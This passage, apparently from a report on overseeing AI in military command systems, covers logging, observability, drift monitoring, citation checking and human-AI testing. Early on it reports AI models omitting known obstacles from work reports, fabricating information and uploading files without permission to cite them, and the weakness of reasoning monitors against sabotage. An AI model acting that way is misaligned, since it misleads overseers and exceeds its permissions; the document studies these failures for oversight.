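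A more ordinary omission, leaving known obstacles out of a report, may matter more to a military staff. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in November, and its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section headed "Blocker Deception". The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the company's summary that both models performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". The increase appeared in two tests. In one example, the file the model was supposed to edit was missing, according to Clubic's *GPT-6.2 arrive dans ChatGPT et Codex*. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, made the omissions less common.

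Suppose a staff officer asks an agent to compare proposed targets with a list of protected sites, and the list fails to load. If the agent's summary doesn't mention the failure, the officer will probably assume that the targets passed the check. Instructing the agent to report obstacles helps, but it is safer to have the ordinary software that opens the file display the failure, so that the warning doesn't depend on what the model writes.

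Thezvi thinks that monitoring a model's written reasoning has, or soon will have, little value where it matters most, though he accepts that monitors can still catch particular attempts at sabotage if they also watch the model's actions. For now, a suspicious passage is good grounds to investigate, but finding none is weak evidence that nothing is wrong, and that evidence has become weaker with each recent model.

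### Citations can be checked

A citation avoids much of this difficulty because a reader can check it without knowing how the model works. If a summary states that a bridge can carry tanks and links to an engineer's survey, the officer can open the survey and look. The officer can do this whether the model used the survey or found it afterwards. This matters because Jonas Wallat and colleagues found in a 2024 experiment that up to 57 percent of citations were unfaithful, meaning that the model had not relied on the document it cited.

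In published tests, AI systems often cited sources that did not fully support their claims. In 2023 Nelson Liu and colleagues checked four AI search engines and found that 74.5 percent of citations supported the sentence they were attached to, and only 51.5 percent of sentences were fully supported. In 2025 Kevin Wu and colleagues tested seven models on medical questions. Even for GPT-4o with web search, then among the best, the sources did not support about 30 percent of individual statements. Newer models have replaced all of these and may well do better, so a headquarters should measure its own system on its own records.

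Small error rates still add up. If 95 percent of citations are sound and errors are independent, a summary with 20 cited claims has a 64 percent chance of containing at least one bad citation:

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

An officer who can't check all 20 should check the two or three claims that would change the decision.

The source itself also needs checking. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals more AI misadventures* reports that in September OpenAI disclosed cases in which its models had fabricated information, and others in which they had uploaded files to the internet without permission in order to cite them. A link to such a file would open normally, and the file might match the claim perfectly. Restricting citations to records that existed before the request would prevent this. It would not have helped at Minab, where even an accurate citation would have pointed to an official database entry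 that was years out of date. Citations also don't show what a summary left out, such as a second survey that found cracks in the bridge.

### Seconds or days

Operators who have only seconds are best served by facts that someone can check against the world, while engineers who have days are best served by experiments on the model.

| Method | Operator with seconds | Engineer with days |
|---|---|---|
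| Heat map | Only to notice that the wrong object is highlighted | Look for shortcuts across hundreds of images, then edit the images to confirm them |
| Shapley values | Unsuitable, too easy to misread | Find inputs that matter more or less than they should |
| Counterfactual | One fact that would change the answer and that the crew can check | Find changes that ought to matter and don't |
| Past cases | Two or three matches with confirmed outcomes | Find wrong labels and missing conditions |
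| Readable model | The rule that applied | Review every rule |
| Planner's scores | The margin over second place, and why the obvious option lost | Vary the weights and see which rankings flip |
| Language model's rationale | A list of claims to check | Remove or change parts of the input and rerun |
| Citation | Open the source for the claim that matters most | Sample several hundred and count how many hold up |

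Engineers can also look inside a language model, but this is slow and often fails. In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying account for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even short prompts took hours of work.

The operator can still benefit from the slow methods if the engineer passes on the result. After a week of painting tyre tracks out of images, an engineer may be able to add one line to the detector's display: "In snow, often mistakes heavy lorries for launchers." An analyst can read that in two seconds, and it is more useful than a heat map of the launch tubes.

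## What must engineers be able to record and reconstruct?

An engineer can paint tyre tracks out of images and rerun a detector only if someone kept the images and the version of the model that processed them. An investigator who asks months later why a staff chose a target needs similar records. The records must contain enough information to distinguish between possible causes, and control engineers have an exact test for this.

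### The mathematical idea of observability

The engineer Rudolf Kalman introduced observability around 1960, for machines whose internal condition nobody could measure directly. Suppose a list of *n* numbers, *x*, describes the hidden state. A matrix A turns each state into the next one, and a matrix C picks out what the instruments measure, *y*:

x(k + 1) = A x(k)

y(k) = C x(k)

The first measurement is then C x(0), the second CA x(0), the third CA² x(0), and so on. Dahleh, Dahleh and Verghese, in *Lectures on Dynamic Systems and Control*, show that an engineer can work out the starting state from these measurements only if

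rank [C; CA; CA²; …; CAⁿ⁻¹] = n

Each semicolon starts a new row. The rank is the largest number of rows that can be chosen so that none is a combination of the others. With *n* unknowns, the engineer needs *n* such rows.

For example, the state of a truck moving along a straight road at constant velocity has two parts, position and velocity, so *n* is 2. If T is the time between measurements, each step adds T times the velocity to the position and leaves the velocity unchanged, so A = [1 T; 0 1].

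| What the sensor measures | C | CA | Rank | What the engineer can recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | [1 0] | [1 T] | 2 | Position and velocity |
| Velocity | [0 1] | [0 1] | 1 | Velocity only |

If a truck moving at constant speed is at 1,000 metres and ten seconds later at 1,150 metres, its velocity is 15 metres per second. But a sensor that measures only velocity returns 15 wherever the truck is, so its readings can't reveal the truck's position. More readings don't help, because in a linear system with *n* state variables, anything that can't be determined from *n* successive readings can't be determined from additional ones.

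Whether engineers can reconstruct a system's state also depends on when they measure it. Dahleh and colleagues give the example of a particle that swings back and forth. If an instrument measures its position exactly once every half swing, the readings alternate between two values, and the velocity cannot be worked out from them.

Nobody can apply the rank test to a whole command system, because its state includes millions of changing values, its behaviour isn't linear, and no engineer can write down its matrix A. Engineers can still ask whether two different internal conditions could leave the same records. If a status light stays green whether a database serves current or old data, more readings of that light will not reveal the problem. A check made every hour on the hour will miss a link that drops for five minutes at half past. Software engineers have the advantage that they can usually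 add a new measurement by changing the code, provided they think of it before the fault occurs.

### Logs, metrics and traces

Engineers mainly use three kinds of record. A metric is a number measured over time, such as how many requests a server handles per second. Metrics take little storage space and are good for setting off alarms, but they don't show which request went wrong. A log is a list of individual events with their times, such as "database link lost, 13:52". A trace follows one request through every program that worked on it. Each program attaches the same identifier to its records, so an engineer can put the steps in order even if they happened on different computers.

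All three can look healthy while an AI model gives wrong answers, because a wrong answer can arrive as quickly as a right one and cause no error message. An AI-enabled system therefore needs further records. Suppose software warns a logistics captain that a tank company will run out of fuel by evening, and recommends sending its fuel trucks to depot 6. The trucks arrive to find the depot almost empty. These are the records an engineer would want:

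| What to record | In this fictional case |
|---|---|
| Model version | Planning model 3.2, installed on June 2 |
| Exact input | The captain's request, plus the standing instructions that the software adds to every request |
| Retrieved documents | Stock record for depot 6, version 7 |
| Tool calls | Four database queries, with the answer to each |
| Settings | Temperature 0.3, which controls how much chance affects the choice of words |
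| Output | "Send the trucks to depot 6" |
| What the human did | Accepted after nine seconds without opening the stock record |

The engineer starts from the alert's identifier and works backwards. The model recommended depot 6 because its third query returned a stock of 80,000 litres. That figure came from version 7 of the record, which a sergeant had entered after a count at 05:40. At 09:15 another brigade took most of the fuel, and the depot entered version 8, which gave 3,000 litres. But the link to the database was down when the model made its query at 14:31, so the software used a copy it had saved at 06:00.

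The model read the record correctly, so retraining it would not fix the fault. The engineer needs to make the software label saved copies with their age, or stop it from using them for stocks that change by the hour. If the log had held only the output, the engineer could not have told this fault from a model misreading the right figure. The last row shows nine seconds without the captain opening the record, which suggests the captain wasn't checking. Hundreds of such entries would be evidence of automation bias.

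The log should include any reasoning the model wrote and classify it as output, because it may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

### Why a rerun may give a different answer

An engineer might try to reproduce the fault by resubmitting the captain's request. With the link restored, the software would find version 8, recommend another depot, and appear to work correctly.

Language models add chance of their own, because they usually pick each word at random from among the likely ones. Setting the temperature to zero removes that source of variation, but small differences can remain. Computers round numbers, so the order of a calculation can change its result. A computer that keeps about 16 digits calculates:

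(10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ = 0

(10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 = 1

Running the same request again may not reproduce the original output. A busy server may group requests differently from one minute to the next, which can change the order in which it adds numbers and slightly change the results. If two possible words are almost tied, that small difference can change which one the model picks, and every later word depends on that choice. The supplier may also have replaced the model since the original request.

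Agents make this worse because they take many steps. If each step has a 98 percent chance of coming out the same way, the chance that all 30 steps of a task do is only about 55 percent:

0.98³⁰ ≈ 0.55

Engineers can reproduce the original run much more closely by replaying the recorded answers to the agent's queries instead of letting it query live databases. They also need a stored copy of the model, which is difficult to get if the model runs only on a supplier's servers. Even then, it is better to run the case 100 times than once. If the model chooses depot 6 in 97 runs with the old stock record and in none with the new one, the engineer has found the cause, even if no run matches the original word for word.

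An investigator who wants to know what the captain saw shouldn't rely on a rerun at all. Only the original record can establish that.

### The Army's memo on NGC2

Gabriele Chiulli, the Army chief technology officer responsible for authorising its new command system, NGC2, found that the prototype lacked some of the most basic records. "We cannot see what users are doing", Chiulli wrote in an internal memo dated September 5, 2025. The Army also could not control who saw what, or verify that the software was secure.

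Stone (2025), in *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk'*, reported for Reuters that any authorised user could open every application and all the data, whatever their clearance or job, and that no log tracked what they did. Misuse was unobservable in the mathematical sense, because the records could have been the same whether or not a spy was using the system.

The platform also hosted applications from other companies that the Army had not assessed for security. One had 25 high-severity flaws in its code. Three more each had over 200 vulnerabilities that still needed assessment, some of which may have turned out to be harmless. Chiulli concluded that the Army should treat the system as "very high risk" because of the likelihood that an enemy could gain "persistent undetectable access". He also blamed an apparent "rush to get capabilities into the system" without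 real oversight, Pomerleau reports in *Army says it’s mitigated ‘critical’ cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*.

Anduril, which led the team that built the prototype, called the memo an "outdated snapshot" and said it had already dealt with the concerns in the normal course of development. Palantir, one of its partners, said nobody had found vulnerabilities in its platform. Palantir's claim may well be true, but it doesn't address the points about user logs or other companies' applications.

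The Army's chief information officer, Leonel Garciga, said the review helped the Army find the problems quickly and mitigate them, according to Collins (2025), in *Army Discovers, Immediately Resolves NGC2 Cybersecurity Risks*. But he also told Reuters that he thought one application still had some vulnerabilities, and that many of the other issues had taken days or weeks to fix. Army officials said the fixes allowed a September 15 exercise to go ahead without delay, according to dev.ua's *US Army finds critical cyber threats in Anduril and Palantir's NGC2*.

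In the Army's defence, security reviews are meant to find such faults in prototypes. But the memo and the exercise were only ten days apart. Engineers can remove a faulty application in that time, but setting up access rules and user logs for a whole platform normally takes longer.

### Expansion, and what is known of the fixes

Congress was cautious about NGC2 at first. A December 2025 version of the annual defence act would have withheld half of the system's development money until the Army secretary submitted a report on it, according to The Washington Times (2025).

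Breaking Defense's *Army picks Anduril to lead Next Gen C2 common data layer baseline* reports that in June 2026 the Army chose Anduril, with Palantir, to provide the shared data layer for the whole service. After a ten-day exercise in the Mojave Desert in July, the Army decided to expand NGC2 beyond the two divisions already testing it. III Armored Corps began receiving the transport and infrastructure layers in September, and I Corps was due to start receiving software for the full system in October.

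On September 30 the Army gave Anduril a $162.8 million contract that could grow to $1.8 billion over five years, according to Military Times' *Anduril awarded contract to expand US Army's next-gen battlefield command system* (2026). Two weeks later, Military Times' *US Army taps 9 companies to build next-gen command and control software* (2026) reported contracts for nine companies to build applications on top of that shared software. The Army tentatively aims to equip 11 divisions and four corps by the end of fiscal 2032. Dan Driscoll, then Army secretary, told senators in May that even five years was too slow.

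The best public account of the fixes is Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026). Officials said every application now goes through code scans, a risk assessment and a technical review before it enters the system, and that security teams keep scanning it afterwards. They also said they had excluded vendors that couldn't meet the requirements. Army Cyber Command has also assessed the system's defences during tests. In one recent test, monitoring tools detected an application behaving unusually and automatically quarantined it while investigators checked whether an attacker had got in.

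These measures address Chiulli's concerns about third-party applications fairly directly, and the quarantine suggests that engineers can now see what applications are doing. It is less clear whether they can see what users are doing. Officials do not appear to have said publicly whether NGC2 now logs each user's actions or limits what each user can open. Confirming either would reveal almost nothing to an enemy, though there may be security reasons for saying little.

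GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026) adds that the Army requires the data layer to include services that monitor performance and help manage security and access, but this doesn't prove that the services exist or work. According to an Army evaluation cited by GAO, a test in January and February 2026 did not include a review of the system's vulnerabilities or trials of the data layer over poor connections, which were left to later events. A May exercise simulated cyber and electromagnetic attacks, but public accounts give few details of how the system performed.

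### Monitoring drift in service

Good logs also let engineers check whether the inputs to a model still resemble those in its tests. One common measure is the population stability index, or PSI. Engineers sort the inputs into bins and compare the share in each bin now with the share in testing:

PSI = Σ (nowᵢ − testᵢ) × ln(nowᵢ / testᵢ)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. Identical shares give zero, and every difference adds to the total. Suppose a launcher detector moves from autumn into winter, and engineers sort its images by brightness:

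| Brightness | Share in testing | Share this week | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark | 20% | 10% | 0.07 |
| Medium | 50% | 30% | 0.10 |
| Bright | 30% | 60% | 0.21 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.38 |

A rule of thumb from bank lending treats a PSI below 0.1 as a small change and one above 0.25 as a large change, so a value of 0.38 should prompt an engineer to test the detector on snowy images. These thresholds are only conventions, and with few images, chance alone can produce a high PSI. With three bins and 20 new images, the average PSI is about 0.1 even if nothing has changed.

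PSI also measures only the inputs. If the enemy starts hiding launchers under nets, the brightness of the images may stay the same while the detector misses most of its targets. To find out whether accuracy has fallen, engineers need ground truth, meaning reliable knowledge of what was there.

In civilian work, people often find out whether a prediction was right without having to investigate. A bank, for example, eventually learns whether a borrower repaid. In war, it may take weeks for anyone to reach a site, a strike may destroy the evidence, and a launcher may drive away before the next satellite pass. Staff may never check the alerts that an analyst rejected, or look for launchers that the detector missed. They may also skip checks that they would normally make. After the Minab strike, the Pentagon reportedly did not order the usual final stage of damage assessment.

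Accuracy measured only on the cases someone checks can mislead. Suppose a detector raises 200 alerts and patrols check the 40 nearest to friendly lines, of which 36 are right. The detector was right on 90 percent of the checked alerts, but the other 160 may be harder cases. Its accuracy across all 200 could be anywhere from 18 percent, if every unchecked alert were wrong, to 98 percent, if every one were right.

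A random sample is much more informative. If a commander can spare a drone for 20 checks a week, engineers should choose the 20 at random and include some rejected alerts and some areas where the detector found nothing. These checks use flying hours that a commander may want for other things. Someone also has to be responsible for the task, and GAO's October survey found that this responsibility was unclear for some Pentagon projects.

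### The costs of keeping records

Full records can be too large for a radio link. If a brigade's software makes 500 recommendations a day, and the full record of each, including retrieved text, takes 200 kilobytes, the day's records total 100 megabytes. Sending them would occupy a 64-kilobit-per-second link for about three and a half hours. Sending a one-kilobyte summary of each recommendation instead would take about a minute in total.

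Transmitting can also get people killed. *III Armored Corps receiving baseline NGC2 capabilities* (Lawrence, 2026) notes that in Ukraine even the smallest signals can lead drones and other weapons to a unit within minutes. Connections can also fail, as they did in the July exercise, when some soldiers temporarily lost access to parts of NGC2. If the only log is on a distant server, it will have gaps when units stop transmitting or lose their connection, which are the times engineers most want to study.

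Engineers can reduce all three problems by recording everything locally and transmitting very little:

| Record | Where it stays | When it moves |
|---|---|---|
| Summary: identifier, model version, hashes of the input and output, what the human did | On the vehicle and at headquarters | With ordinary message traffic |
| Full record: input, tool calls and their answers, settings, output | On an encrypted drive in the vehicle | By cable when the unit stops or returns |
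| Source images and documents | In their original databases, which must keep old versions | When an investigator needs them |

If the enemy destroys the vehicle, the full record is lost, but headquarters still knows which model made the recommendation and who accepted it. Software can also keep more detail when something unusual happens, such as an override or a near tie between options, and less for routine queries. But a silent failure looks routine, so engineers should also keep full records for a random sample of ordinary cases.

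Logs are also worth stealing, because a month of a commander's questions to a planning tool could reveal more about the next operation than any single document. Public-key encryption helps because the vehicle can write to its log without holding the private key needed to read it. An enemy who captures the vehicle can't read the log, but neither can the unit's own engineer during a fault. A reasonable compromise is to leave the last few hours readable and encrypt the rest.

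An intruder may delete log entries to hide evidence. If each entry includes a hash of the one before it, engineers can detect a deletion from the middle of the log but not the removal of the most recent entries, which is another reason to send summaries to headquarters. The system should also log each time staff read the logs.

Ownership of the records can be as big an obstacle to reconstructing events as technology. The Brennan Center's *The Business of Military AI* warns that companies are increasingly involved in testing and overseeing technologies in which they have a financial stake. A company that runs a system may also hold the records of its mistakes, or store them in a format that only its own tools can open. The military can avoid this with a contract that gives it ownership of the logs and requires the vendor to deliver them in an open format, including the standing instructions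 given to the model. Vendors may object that those instructions are trade secrets, which is much easier to settle before signing than after an accident.

Operators may object to this logging most of all. A log that shows a captain accepted a recommendation in nine seconds can help designers fix a bad screen, but a superior can also use it to punish the captain. Operators who expect that may open every source record, wait 30 seconds, and click "accept" without having read anything. The log would then look better even though they hadn't checked more carefully, and engineers would lose one of their few measures of automation bias.

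Airlines faced a similar problem with flight data, and many agreed to study the data for safety without using it to discipline pilots for ordinary mistakes. A headquarters could give engineers the timings without names and keep the names in a separate file. Investigators will sometimes need that file, for example after a strike on a school, so the rules should state in advance who can open it and for what reasons.

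## How are oversight tools tested?

To find out whether an oversight tool helps operators catch wrong recommendations, testers need cases with known answers and operators who decide them with and without the tool. Logs of real use can't replace this test. A log can record that a captain accepted a recommendation in nine seconds, but not whether the captain would have caught a wrong one. Many evaluations rely on easier measures, such as asking operators whether they like the tool, and those results can look good even when the operators are making bad decisions.

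### Asking operators what they think

The easiest test to run is a questionnaire. *Measures for explainable AI* (Hoffman and colleagues, 2023) provides a satisfaction scale of seven statements about an explanation, such as that it has enough detail or is useful for the user's goals. Users rate each statement from 1 to 5. A separate trust scale has eight statements, including one about being wary of the tool.

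Low scores can help a designer spot a confusing screen, but high scores are harder to interpret. Hoffman and colleagues point out that people may say they are satisfied with an explanation when their understanding is incomplete or wrong. High trust is a good sign only if the tool deserves it. People can also misjudge whether a tool saves them time. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025) describes an experiment by the evaluator METR in which software developers took 19 percent longer when using the AI tools available at the time, but believed they had been 20 percent faster.

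Testers usually measure workload with the NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX, which NASA researchers created for aviation. After a task, the operator rates mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration from 0 to 100. On the performance scale, 0 is good and 100 is poor. In the original version, operators weighted the six ratings by importance. Most testers now take a plain average because it is quicker, according to *Bringing usability testing to the front lines*.

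An operator who gives workload ratings of 85, 5, 80, 20, 80 and 30 gets the same average score, 50, as one who answers 50 every time. Only the separate ratings show that the first operator was rushed. A low score isn't always good, because an operator who accepts everything without checking also has little work to do.

### Testing what operators understand

In a prediction task, testers show an operator a case and ask what the AI will do with it. An analyst who knows that the detector mistakes heavy lorries for launchers in snow should predict a false alarm when shown a heavy lorry in snow. Hoffman and colleagues also recommend asking how confident the person is and why. Testers need to include plenty of cases that the AI gets wrong. If the AI is right 90 percent of the time, someone who always predicts that it will be right scores 90 percent without understanding its mistakes.

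Hoffman and colleagues advise using more than one method to test how well people understand a system, because understanding a system and using it well are different skills. They cite one experiment in which people who drew better diagrams of a system were no better at predicting what it would do, and another in which people ran a simulated industrial process well with a limited or even mistaken idea of how it worked. Ten to 12 representative participants can be enough for this part of an evaluation.

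Testers can use the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) to measure whether operators understand the situation. They stop a simulation at an unpredictable moment and ask questions at each of Endsley's three levels, such as which contacts are climbing, which could be airliners, and which will come within range first. They then compare the answers with those of experts who know everything about the scenario.

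*Measuring Situation Awareness* (Moens, Lydon and colleagues, 2026) lists 38 measures from 14 earlier reviews. Of these, SAGAT has the strongest evidence. It detected a difference that researchers expected in 85.5 percent of 152 studies, and in 94 percent of the 64 that used it as intended. A rival technique, in which testers ask questions while the simulation keeps running, had a detection rate of 64 percent. These rates may be too high, because researchers are less likely to publish a study that finds no difference. Operators' ratings of their own awareness mostly did not match their SAGAT scores, and seem to reflect confidence and workload instead.

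Testers can't use SAGAT in most real operations because they have to stop the action to ask their questions. Reviewers disagree about whether these interruptions distort performance in a simulator, although none of 11 studies that checked found that they did. Testers also have to analyze a job carefully to write the questions, and can't easily reuse them for a different job.

For an AI-enabled command system, some questions should be about the system itself, such as which feeds are down and how old a launcher's reported position is. Asking the new watch on the Gettysburg whether IFF was working would have exposed the gap in the handover.

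A slower method is based on the after-action review, in which soldiers compare what they expected in an exercise with what happened. Dodge, Khanna and colleagues adapted it for judging AI agents in *After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI)*. In experiments with a strategy game, participants watched a replay that paused every few decisions. They predicted the agent's next move, described what it then did, and explained why they thought it had done so. In a later experiment by Khanna, Dodge and colleagues, people who followed the procedure were on average almost six times as likely to find any particular bug as people who didn't. A unit could use the procedure after an exercise to add to the list of known weaknesses on a detector's display, but it can't show whether anyone would have caught the same fault during a watch.

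### Over-reliance and under-reliance

Over-reliance is accepting the AI's output when it is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting it when it is right. Appropriate reliance avoids both. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* mentions a pilot in an earlier Pentagon test who switched off an AI assistant because he was convinced it would endanger him. That was under-reliance if the assistant was safe, and good judgment if it wasn't, so testers must know how good the AI's output was before they can score the decision.

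Suppose two groups of operators each judge the same 200 recommendations, of which 160 are right and 40 are wrong. One group uses tool A and the other uses tool B. Assume that rejecting a wrong recommendation always leads to the right decision.

| | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Right outputs accepted, of 160 | 150 | 136 |
| Wrong outputs accepted, of 40 | 30 | 16 |
| Correct decisions, of 200 | 160 (80%) | 160 (80%) |
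| Over-reliance | 30/40 = 75% | 16/40 = 40% |
| Under-reliance | 10/160 = 6% | 24/160 = 15% |

Operators with tool A let through almost twice as many errors as those with tool B, even though both groups were 80 percent accurate. Operators who accepted every recommendation without checking would also score 80 percent.

A measure from signal detection theory, d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), captures how well people tell right outputs from wrong ones:

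d′ = z(share of right outputs accepted) − z(share of wrong outputs accepted)

The function z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A share of 50 percent becomes 0, and 84 percent becomes about 1.

Tool A: z(0.9375) − z(0.75) ≈ 1.53 − 0.67 = 0.86

Tool B: z(0.85) − z(0.40) ≈ 1.04 + 0.25 = 1.29

A d′ of zero would mean that operators accepted wrong outputs as readily as right ones. Tool B's higher d′ means that its operators were better at telling the two apart, not just more suspicious. If operators with tool A became cautious enough to accept only 40 percent of wrong outputs, but got no better at telling wrong from right, they would accept about 73 percent of right outputs, compared with 85 percent for tool B.

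Which tool to buy also depends on which kind of error does more harm. Tool B is better if accepting a wrong output does more harm than rejecting a right one, as when the output is a target for a planned strike. If the outputs are warnings of incoming missiles, rejecting a right one may be far worse, so a navy might prefer tool A. The assumption behind the 80 percent figure matters too, since an operator who rejects a bad route still has to find a good one.

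Researchers often leave these distinctions out. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) found only 22 studies since 2018 that met its criteria for measuring appropriate reliance objectively. Of those, only 16 reported the accuracy of final decisions, 13 over-reliance, and eight under-reliance.

Acceptance also doesn't show whether the AI changed anyone's mind, because the operator may have reached the same conclusion alone. In 20 of the 22 studies, participants therefore gave their own answer before they saw the AI's. Researchers could then count how often people switched from a wrong answer to the AI's correct one, and how often they kept a correct answer despite bad advice. But committing to an answer first may make people more careful than they would be on an ordinary watch.

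If a crew has 140 seconds to decide, the share of decisions it makes in that time is more useful than its average decision time. Testers should also time decisions about right and wrong outputs separately. If operators spend no longer on the wrong ones, they probably aren't noticing anything odd.

In 20 of the 22 studies, the participants were lay people, often crowd workers recruited online. According to research that Raees and Papangelis cite, people check AI advice more carefully when a mistake would have consequences for them. Participants sorting online posts may therefore not behave like members of a targeting cell. The studies' methods are much more applicable to a headquarters than their results.

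### Planting faults

An accurate AI model makes too few mistakes for testers to estimate how much operators over-rely on it. If it is wrong 2 percent of the time, 200 test cases will contain only about four errors. Testers can solve this by fault injection, which means deliberately putting faults into a simulation and seeing whether the operators notice.

| Fault | What testers do | What a good crew does |
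|---|---|---|
| Stale data | Hold one ship's position still for ten minutes while the rest of the map moves | Asks for a new sighting before using the position |
| Lost feed | Cut off friend-or-foe replies but leave the status light green | Stops treating a missing reply as a sign of an enemy |
| Confident error | Label a fuel tanker "launcher, 95%" | Rejects the label or asks for another image |

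*Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) proposes similar exercises for organisations whose staff may depend too much on AI. It sorts cases by whether the AI's advice is better than, similar to or worse than what the person would have done alone. This suggests planting errors that operators usually catch without the AI. If they miss such an error when using the AI, the AI probably caused the miss. Missing an error that nobody would have caught anyway is little evidence of over-reliance.

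Some test sessions must contain no faults. Otherwise a crew can score well by reporting a fault every few minutes, and testers won't see how many false alarms it raises. Noticing the faults was not enough on the Gettysburg, so testers should pass a crew only if the officer deciding whether to fire hears about the fault in time.

These tests belong in simulators and exercises. If operators learn that testers put false data into live systems, they may dismiss a real warning as a drill. Fault injection also covers only the faults that someone thought of.

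### Joint activity testing

An average score can hide poor performance on the worst cases. Joint activity testing addresses this by measuring how well people and AI perform together when the AI is right, slightly wrong and badly wrong. Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods began developing it in 2020, particularly with medicine and defence in mind, according to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025). They plot the team's performance against the quality of the AI's output on what *Designing for Work with Intelligent Entities* (2024) calls joint performance graphs.

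Their largest published test involved 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses. Each reviewed ten past intensive-care cases and rated how worried they were about the patient, on a scale up to 10. A good performance meant high ratings for patients who went on to have an emergency and low ratings for the others. Participants worked under four conditions:

- no AI
- an AI prediction, as a percentage, of how likely the patient was to need emergency care
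- AI annotations marking the relevant data
- both the prediction and the annotations

When the AI's predictions were most accurate, participants were 53 to 67 percent better at distinguishing emergencies from other cases than they were without AI, but they were 96 to 120 percent worse when the predictions were most misleading. Suppose that without AI, their average concern rating was four points higher for emergencies than for other cases. A fall of 100 percent would eliminate that difference, and a fall of 120 percent would leave them slightly more concerned about the patients who were fine.

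The participants handled some cases easily on their own but misjudged the same cases when the screen showed a misleading prediction. Follow-up analysis suggested that they could not reliably tell when the prediction was wrong. Annotating the prediction made little difference.

Most participants were undergraduates who worked alone on past cases, so the percentages can't predict how a battle staff would perform. But the study shows that a human-AI team can do worse than its human members would alone, which a test of the AI by itself could not show.

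A buyer can use the same approach to find out how wrong an AI can be before staff are better off without it. Here are invented results for a targeting tool:

| Quality of the AI's output | Correct decisions, staff alone | Correct decisions, staff with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 70% | 92% |
| Slightly wrong | 70% | 64% |
| Badly wrong but plausible | 70% | 30% |

If the AI is right in 80 percent of cases, slightly wrong in 10 percent and badly wrong in 10 percent, staff make 83 percent of decisions correctly with the AI, compared with 70 percent alone. If the enemy puts out decoys, so that the AI is right in only half the cases and badly wrong in 40 percent, staff with the AI make only 64 percent of decisions correctly. A buyer who saw only a single average from peacetime trials would not have known to expect this drop.

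The method is slower and more expensive than automatic tests of an algorithm, and designing the cases takes expertise. Its developers favour it but acknowledge these drawbacks in AI Frontiers, and they are building software to make it easier.

### The Air Force's DASH experiments

The best-known American trials of AI for battle planning are the three Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), which the US Air Force ran in 2025. The first tested software that helped operators work out which actions against a contact were possible, permissible and desirable. Average decision time fell to a seventh, according to Aerospace America. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reports that the Air Force claimed the AI made no more mistakes than people did.

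In the second experiment, in July, six companies and one military team had two weeks to build tools that matched weapons to targets. Major General Robert Claude, an officer on the joint team behind the experiments, said that the software produced ten plans in about eight seconds, while human staff produced three in about 16 minutes. But he added that the AI's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". For example, he said, the software might choose an infrared-guided weapon without accounting for cloud that would block the weapon's sensor. He blamed the short development time and expected later versions to do better.

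The U.S. Department of War's official account, *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), described the software's accuracy as "on par" with human performance. That fits with the general's remarks if people's plans had flaws too. It also reports that 70 percent of recommendations were valid in one case, and that a single adjustment would have raised the figure above 90 percent.

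Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. No crew could check them all, since each tool produced about 300 per problem, or one every 0.6 seconds. A planner who can look at only three has to rely on the software's ranking, and in a quick look could easily miss a mistake such as choosing an infrared weapon on a cloudy day.

The third experiment, in September, added operators from Canada and Britain and set harder problems. The operators had to plan airstrikes, redirect aircraft whose base was damaged, investigate a strange electronic signal and protect a disabled ship. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the Air Force's own account, reports that 97 percent of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid. People took about 19 minutes to produce plans, and 48 percent of those were viable. The organisers said they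 saw no hallucinations.

The comparison favoured the software in several ways. The 97 percent is the best tool's score, and the Air Force did not publish scores for the other tools or for the best human planners. Colonel John Ohlund, who led the experiment, said in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* that he had deliberately taken operators outside their normal training. One was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone worked from about 20 pages of unfamiliar, unclassified material, but the company behind the best tool had first cleaned up the data so that its software could read it. Staff added weather by hand, for instance by declaring an airfield closed, so the trial was a weak test for the kind of weather mistake the general had described in the second experiment's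 plans. Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use.

The published figures measure the quality of the plans but not whether operators caught the bad ones, which is what matters for oversight. If 3 percent of a tool's plans are bad and errors are independent, a list of ten plans has a 26 percent chance of containing at least one bad one.

Operators might spot nearly all of these, or they might pick one whenever it was at the top of the list. The Air Force may already know which, because in the second experiment it compared crews with and without the tools. Its researchers collected data on operators' performance, workload and teamwork, but the public accounts include no figures for these measures.

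Henley reports that operators trusted the tools more as the third experiment went on. One lieutenant, sceptical at first, described some of the outputs as "80% solutions" that made a good starting point. That is a sensible way to treat them, but a rise in trust can't show whether the operators found what was wrong or missing.

### Who does the testing?

The Pentagon is familiar with the idea of testing people and equipment together. US law defines operational testing as a field test under realistic combat conditions to determine whether equipment is effective and suitable for typical military users. Guidance on applying this to AI is less mature. In *Human-centred Test and Evaluation of Military AI*, a session at an international summit in Seoul, Helmer, Boardman and colleagues (2024) observed that experts had discussed testing algorithms extensively but testing human-machine teams much less.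 They left open how to build human considerations into reliable tests and how to train people to run them.

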